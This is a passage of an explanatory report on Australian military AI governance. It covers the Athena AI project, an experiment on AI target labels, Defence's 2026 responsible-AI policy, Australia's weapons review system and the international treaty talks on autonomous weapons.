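The Athena AI project began in 2018, before the workshop, and some of its methods became tools in the Method. Roberson and colleagues are therefore describing a project that was both a source of the Method and an application of it.

Athena AI is software that alerts a human operator to people and objects that an attacker must not target. It recognises civilians, protected symbols and signs of injury or surrender. A former ADF legal officer wrote scenarios about difficult targeting decisions, and the developers used them to plan the interface and the software's rules. Engineers then worked with philosophers, lawyers and human-factors specialists on a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months.

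The team also used the Data Ethics Canvas, a worksheet from the Open Data Institute, to consider questions such as what would happen if the system mislabelled something. It recorded the risks it identified in an ethical risk matrix, with an action, a responsible person and a date for each. At every project milestone, the team checked whether it had dealt with each risk, designed it out or still needed to watch it. Roberson and colleagues do not report using the checklist or the LEAPP.

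Roberson and colleagues do report changes to the product, but they do not explain which ones came from the risk matrix. The team added to the AI's training to reduce ethical risks. Operators can see the reasoning behind the software's advice, including the probability of blast damage and the AI's confidence. Engineers can trace each neural network back to its training data and to its results on video it had not seen before. These are sensible features, but some might have come from ordinary good engineering rather than the matrix.

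"Improved ethical decision making" was a core performance indicator from the start of the project. The article gives no results for it, such as error rates, a comparison of operators with and without the software, or a count of the risks identified using the matrix. The successes it reports are an ethics-focused culture and business growth. DSTG's researchers on human-autonomy teaming were to evaluate the product independently, and researchers at the University of the Sunshine Coast were working on ways to measure performance.

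The nearest published measurement is in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues. In August and September 2024 they ran experiments with trainee officers in Canberra. Each participant played a gunner protecting colleagues and decided whether to shoot a person who appeared on video with a weapon or a harmless object. Some clips had labels imitating those of tools such as Athena AI, and the labels could be wrong. Fifty-four people watched clear video, and another 27 watched darker, blurred versions.

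The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether the trainees made the correct decision, in either clear or blurred video, even though the trainees needed help in some cases. When clear video showed a person in military clothing, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94 per cent if the person held a rifle but only 32 per cent if the person held an oddly shaped camera. Correct labels did not significantly improve the results.

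The experiments don't show that Athena AI is useless. Half the labels across the full set of clips were wrong, so it was reasonable to ignore them, and many participants stopped trusting them after the first mistake. The clips also lasted about 20 seconds, which some participants found slow, and people under more pressure might rely more on labels. Even so, the experiments show that a correct on-screen warning is not enough to change what people do.

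### Who has used the tools

Devitt co-wrote the Method and both case studies, and Jason Scholz co-wrote the Method and the Athena AI article. This overlap gave the researchers good access to the systems and to the thinking behind the tools, and it does not make the findings wrong. Gaetjens and colleagues still published a long list of the Method's faults.

The overlap matters more when judging whether anyone else could use the tools. For example, Gaetjens and colleagues learned from a conversation with Devitt that the Method's authors hoped users would see the grouping of topics under facets as something they could adapt. A contractor who had only the document would not get that help. There appears to be no published application of the tools from 2025 or 2026, and none by a team without one of the Method's authors.

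## What Australian Defence has made binding

In March 2026 the Australian Department of Defence published its *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. Staff must follow the policy's rules, whereas project teams could choose whether to use the Method's questions and tools. The policy applies to the department (including DSTG), the ADF and the Australian Submarine Agency, and covers AI for combat and for office work, from research to decommissioning.

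The Australian Signals Directorate, which collects electronic intelligence and runs cyber operations, follows its own framework, *Ethical AI in the ASD*.

The policy is binding in the way an employer's rules are. It is not a statute, sets no penalties, and gives outsiders no way to complain about a breach.

### The three requirements

The first requirement is that Defence's use of AI must comply with Australian law and the country's international obligations, including international humanitarian law and human rights law. Staff must consider the law when they design, buy or use a system.

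The second is to follow five principles:

- **Accountable:** people use informed judgement, and Defence can attribute every outcome to an identifiable official.
- **Bias and harm mitigation:** the design lets people detect and correct unintended bias and harm that they could reasonably have anticipated.
- **Explainable:** people can trace how a system's inputs relate to its outputs.
- **Human-centric:** staff consider the planned, likely and potential effects on people.
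- **Reliable and secure:** the system works dependably for a well-defined use, resists interference and has provisions for failure.

The third requirement is proportionate controls, meaning stronger safeguards for systems that could have worse consequences. These safeguards include testing, training, reporting and reviews after an incident. Software that schedules truck repairs would need fewer of them than software that identifies targets. But the policy doesn't define levels of risk or match controls to them, so two teams could treat the same system differently. The Method left a similar gap because it set no threshold for the LEAPP.

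Each system also needs a "control model", which describes how people interact with the machine and keep control while it operates. The policy's examples are a person approving each action, a person supervising the machine and stepping in when necessary, human-machine teaming, and machine-machine teaming. The official in charge chooses the model to suit the system's purpose and limitations. The policy does not reserve any decision for a human in every case, so it does not in itself require a person to approve each attack.

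The Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre is responsible both for developing ways to monitor compliance and for accelerating Defence's use of AI. These jobs could conflict when a promising system is late and its safety evidence is incomplete. Parliamentary committees and the Auditor-General can examine Defence from outside, and the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security oversees its intelligence agencies, but the policy gives none of these overseers new powers over AI.

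### The Accountable Officer

Every AI capability has an Accountable Officer, the official who answers for it at its current stage. This might be a design authority during development and a capability manager once the system is in service. The officer can delegate authority to others but remains accountable, and accountability can never pass to the machine.

Before handing a system over, the officer must document and accept its risks, limitations and controls, and explain them to the next officer. Defence must also document the transfer. Suppose a program that recognises vehicles sometimes mistakes ambulances for trucks at dusk. The officer in charge of development has to record this, and the officer who takes over has to know about it before putting the program into service. If an ambulance is later hit, investigators can find out who knew about the fault and who accepted it. All officials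 remain accountable for their own contributions, even after they change jobs.

This improves on the Method's checklist and assurance plan, which a team could complete without naming anyone responsible. It also reduces the risk that the operator closest to an accident takes all the blame.

The policy only partly answers the Allied IMPACT case study's question of how much an operator must know about a recommendation before it is fair to hold them accountable for approving it. The Accountable Officer is usually someone other than the operator, often far from the operation. The policy requires this officer to make sure that users have training and support that match the risk. It also requires staff to exercise "informed judgement" but doesn't define "informed", so it is unclear whether an operator with ten seconds and a one-line explanation would qualify.

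More training would not solve the whole problem. Assaad, Dorsey and Renic, who edited the Australian Army Journal's 2026 special issue, *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, point out that AI can change the "choice architecture" of a decision, including which options people see, how the information appears and how long they have to respond. They ask whether human operators can remain more than "morally inert actioning devices". An Allied IMPACT operator with no suitable play to call could understand every option and still have little control over the result.

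Assaad and colleagues also ask who will suffer when policies on military technology go wrong, and answer that in war it is too often the innocent. The Australian policy mentions civilians only when referring to Defence's own civilian staff and functions. People in a war zone are covered only by its general duties to obey the law and consider effects on humans.

### Did the Method influence the policy?

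Most of the Method's five facets have a clear counterpart in the policy.

| Facet | Closest part of the 2026 policy | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Accountable Officers | The policy requires an identifiable official at every stage |
| Governance | Proportionate controls and control models | The policy requires controls but gives less detail on human factors |
| Trust | Reliable and secure systems; testing | The policy has no specific rules on supply chains or sovereign capability |
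| Law | Lawfulness, including Article 36 reviews | The policy is broader but doesn't mention surrender or protected symbols |
| Traceability | Explainable systems; documented handovers | The policy requires records of who accepted a risk as well as traceable outputs |

The resemblance is weak evidence of influence. The policy doesn't mention the checklist, the risk matrix or the LEAPP. Its list of related documents omits the Method but includes Australia's civilian AI principles from 2019, the government's 2024 policy on AI in the public service and three international documents on military AI. Defence says it developed its principles with the civilian framework and the public service policy in mind. The Method also drew on the civilian principles, so the similarities could come from that shared source.

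The five AI principles that the British Ministry of Defence adopted in 2022 are an even closer match: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Each has a counterpart among Australia's five, and one has the same name. Based on similarity alone, the case for British influence is stronger than the case for the Method's influence.

Direct evidence that the tools are binding would be a contract that requires a LEAPP, or doctrine that requires staff to use the matrix. The services' strategies for robotic systems are of limited help. The Army published its first in 2018 and the Navy published its strategy in 2020, so neither could have adopted the Method, which DSTG released in 2021. The Army's second edition, published in 2022, could have drawn on it, but a reference in a strategy would be weaker evidence than a requirement that a project team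 use one of the tools.

Britain also has a more detailed rulebook, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published in November 2024. It has about the same force as the Australian policy, since both are internal directions, not laws. But JSP 936 specifies much more, including a process for project teams to assess ethical risk and senior officers in each part of the ministry responsible for making sure staff follow the rules. The Australian policy is 11 pages long and leaves most procedures for Defence to develop.

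Some of the policy's content reflects the three international documents. Australia endorsed the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. The declaration calls for legal reviews, training, testing, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, and safeguards such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The policy covers such safeguards only in general terms, as provision for failure. The other two documents are the Call to Action from the 2023 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague and the Blueprint for Action from the 2024 REAIM summit in Seoul. None of the three is legally binding, but Defence says its policy implements Australia's commitments under all of them.

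International agreement has since become harder to reach. At the third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and the United States and China were not among them. The Australian policy, published the following month, does not refer to that document.

### How Australia controls weapons

Weapons come under older and more detailed arrangements. In 2019 Australia gave the UN talks on autonomous weapons a paper on its system of control. Each control builds on the earlier ones, according to the summary in Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS*. The international law blog Opinio Juris (2024) describes the system as having nine stages, starting with the government's strategic priorities.

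Here is how the stages might work for an invented weapon, an uncrewed aircraft that searches for armoured vehicles and attacks those it recognises:

1. The government decides that the weapon fits its strategy and Australia's legal obligations.
2. Designers restrict it to armoured vehicles and give operators a way to call it off.
3. Engineers test it, and lawyers conduct an Article 36 review. They conclude that its use is lawful in open country but not in towns.
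4. Defence accepts it into service and certifies the people who will operate and maintain it.
5. Planners decide whether it is suitable for a particular operation.
6. Commanders limit where, for how long and against what it may be used.
7. Crews train with those limits and with the software version they will take on the operation.
8. During the operation, rules of engagement and the ADF's targeting process govern each launch.
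9. Afterwards, investigators examine what it hit and report any faults to the designers.

The system's great strength is that it applies control at several stages. A person who approves the use of a badly tested weapon has little control over it. Limits on where and when the weapon can be used can also prevent many accidents before anyone launches it. Opinio Juris describes the same advantage, saying that the approach brings several overlapping processes into the debate, each addressing a different legal question.

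But most of the nine stages come before the launch, when people have to predict what the weapon will encounter. If a bus full of refugees enters the area an hour after launch, the earlier controls help only if someone anticipated the problem, for example by keeping the search short or by making the weapon abandon its attack when it detects something unfamiliar. The system also depends on people passing on what they know. For example, the lawyers' finding about towns helps only if it reaches the commander who sets the limits.

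Another difficulty is that software can change after the review. In the example, engineers might retrain the aircraft's recognition program on new pictures of tanks. The update could make it better at finding tanks but worse at ignoring tractors, and the lawyers' conclusion would then rest on tests of the old version. The 2026 policy requires staff to seek legal advice as early as possible and to find out at which stage or stages a review is necessary. It therefore allows for more than one review but doesn't define how large a change must be to require another.

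One solution is to freeze the software before each deployment and treat every significant update as a new version that needs its own tests and legal advice. This would be slow if an enemy changed its camouflage every week. It also would not work for a weapon that keeps learning during an operation, since there would be no fixed version to review. Lawyers could approve such a weapon only if engineers had shown that its learning could not take it outside tested limits. The policy has no specific rule about this.

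Australia held an international meeting of experts on legal reviews in Sydney in March 2023. But Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews, so outsiders usually can't tell how well a review was done.

### The dispute over a treaty

Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of New South Wales, thinks these controls are not enough. In 2017 he organised an open letter in which more than 100 Australian AI researchers asked the prime minister to support an international ban on weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. The letter's moral argument is that a machine should not decide who lives and dies.

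Walsh also argues that autonomous weapons would let a few people carry out a massacre. An army needs many people to do this, and some of them may refuse, which the machines would never do. He adds that cheap autonomous weapons would spread to dictators and terrorists. Australia's own reviews would not stop that spread, so this argument could be right even if the system of control works perfectly.

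Walsh argues that a ban can be useful without being perfect, because it stigmatises a weapon and discourages arms companies from selling it. The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons is an example, though armies had less to lose by giving those up. He is answering the usual objections that the worst governments would ignore a ban, and that inspectors would struggle to tell a remotely piloted drone from an autonomous one when the difference is a software update.

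Australian campaigners have made similar demands, including in SafeGround's *Australia Out of the Loop* (2020). Human Rights Watch (2024) contrasts the government's caution on autonomous weapons with its earlier role in creating the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions.

The government has held that existing law and control throughout a weapon's life are sufficient. In its 2018 statement *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, the Australian Permanent Mission in Geneva called a ban "premature" because states had no agreed definition of the weapons and no broad understanding of the technology. It added that uncontrolled or unpredictable systems have no military utility. That is a good reason for the ADF not to want a weapon that might attack its own troops, but it is less reassuring for civilians, because a weapon can be predictable enough to be useful and still kill them by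 mistake.

In 2023 Australia co-sponsored a set of draft articles with the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. The articles are worded like a treaty but mostly state what the sponsors think the law already requires. For example, they would prohibit autonomous weapons designed to attack civilians, and would have states limit a weapon's targets, area and time of operation when necessary. Agreement on such details could make weak legal reviews easier to challenge. But a weapon that could comply with existing law would remain legal even if it chose human targets itself, so the draft does not meet Walsh's central demand.

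### Where the talks stand

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that makes decisions by consensus. By September 2026, 76 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of a text from the convention's expert group, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Seventy of those states were parties to the convention, a majority of its 128 members.

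Australia has been active in the talks. In May 2025 the Australian Mission to the United Nations (2025) welcomed the expert group's progress in a joint statement on behalf of Australia and 20 other countries. In a working paper that November, Australia (2025) described the convention as "equipped to address new weapons technologies", promised to do its utmost for a successful outcome and demanded an end to obstruction. The paper did not call for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

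In October 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the convention's parties start negotiations (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) that a later draft by Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian diplomat, allowed for 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years.

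A clear majority supported negotiating a binding agreement when the parties met in Geneva in November, but Russia and the United States weakened the text over several days. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about two in the morning on the last night, the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been deleted. The parties agreed on 21 November to elaborate an instrument by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding.

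Australia, a party to the convention, went along with this consensus. This is weak evidence of what it wanted, because New Zealand also went along after asking for much more. The new mandate is compatible with Australia's long-standing position, since an instrument that only restates existing law would satisfy the mandate.

Løvold, who works for an advocacy group that favours a treaty, concludes that states serious about the issue will have to pursue it elsewhere. Supporters of the bans on landmines and cluster munitions did that, and Australia joined both treaties. If states did the same for autonomous weapons, Russia and the United States would have no veto over the text, and Australia would have to decide whether to sign a treaty that its closest ally rejects.
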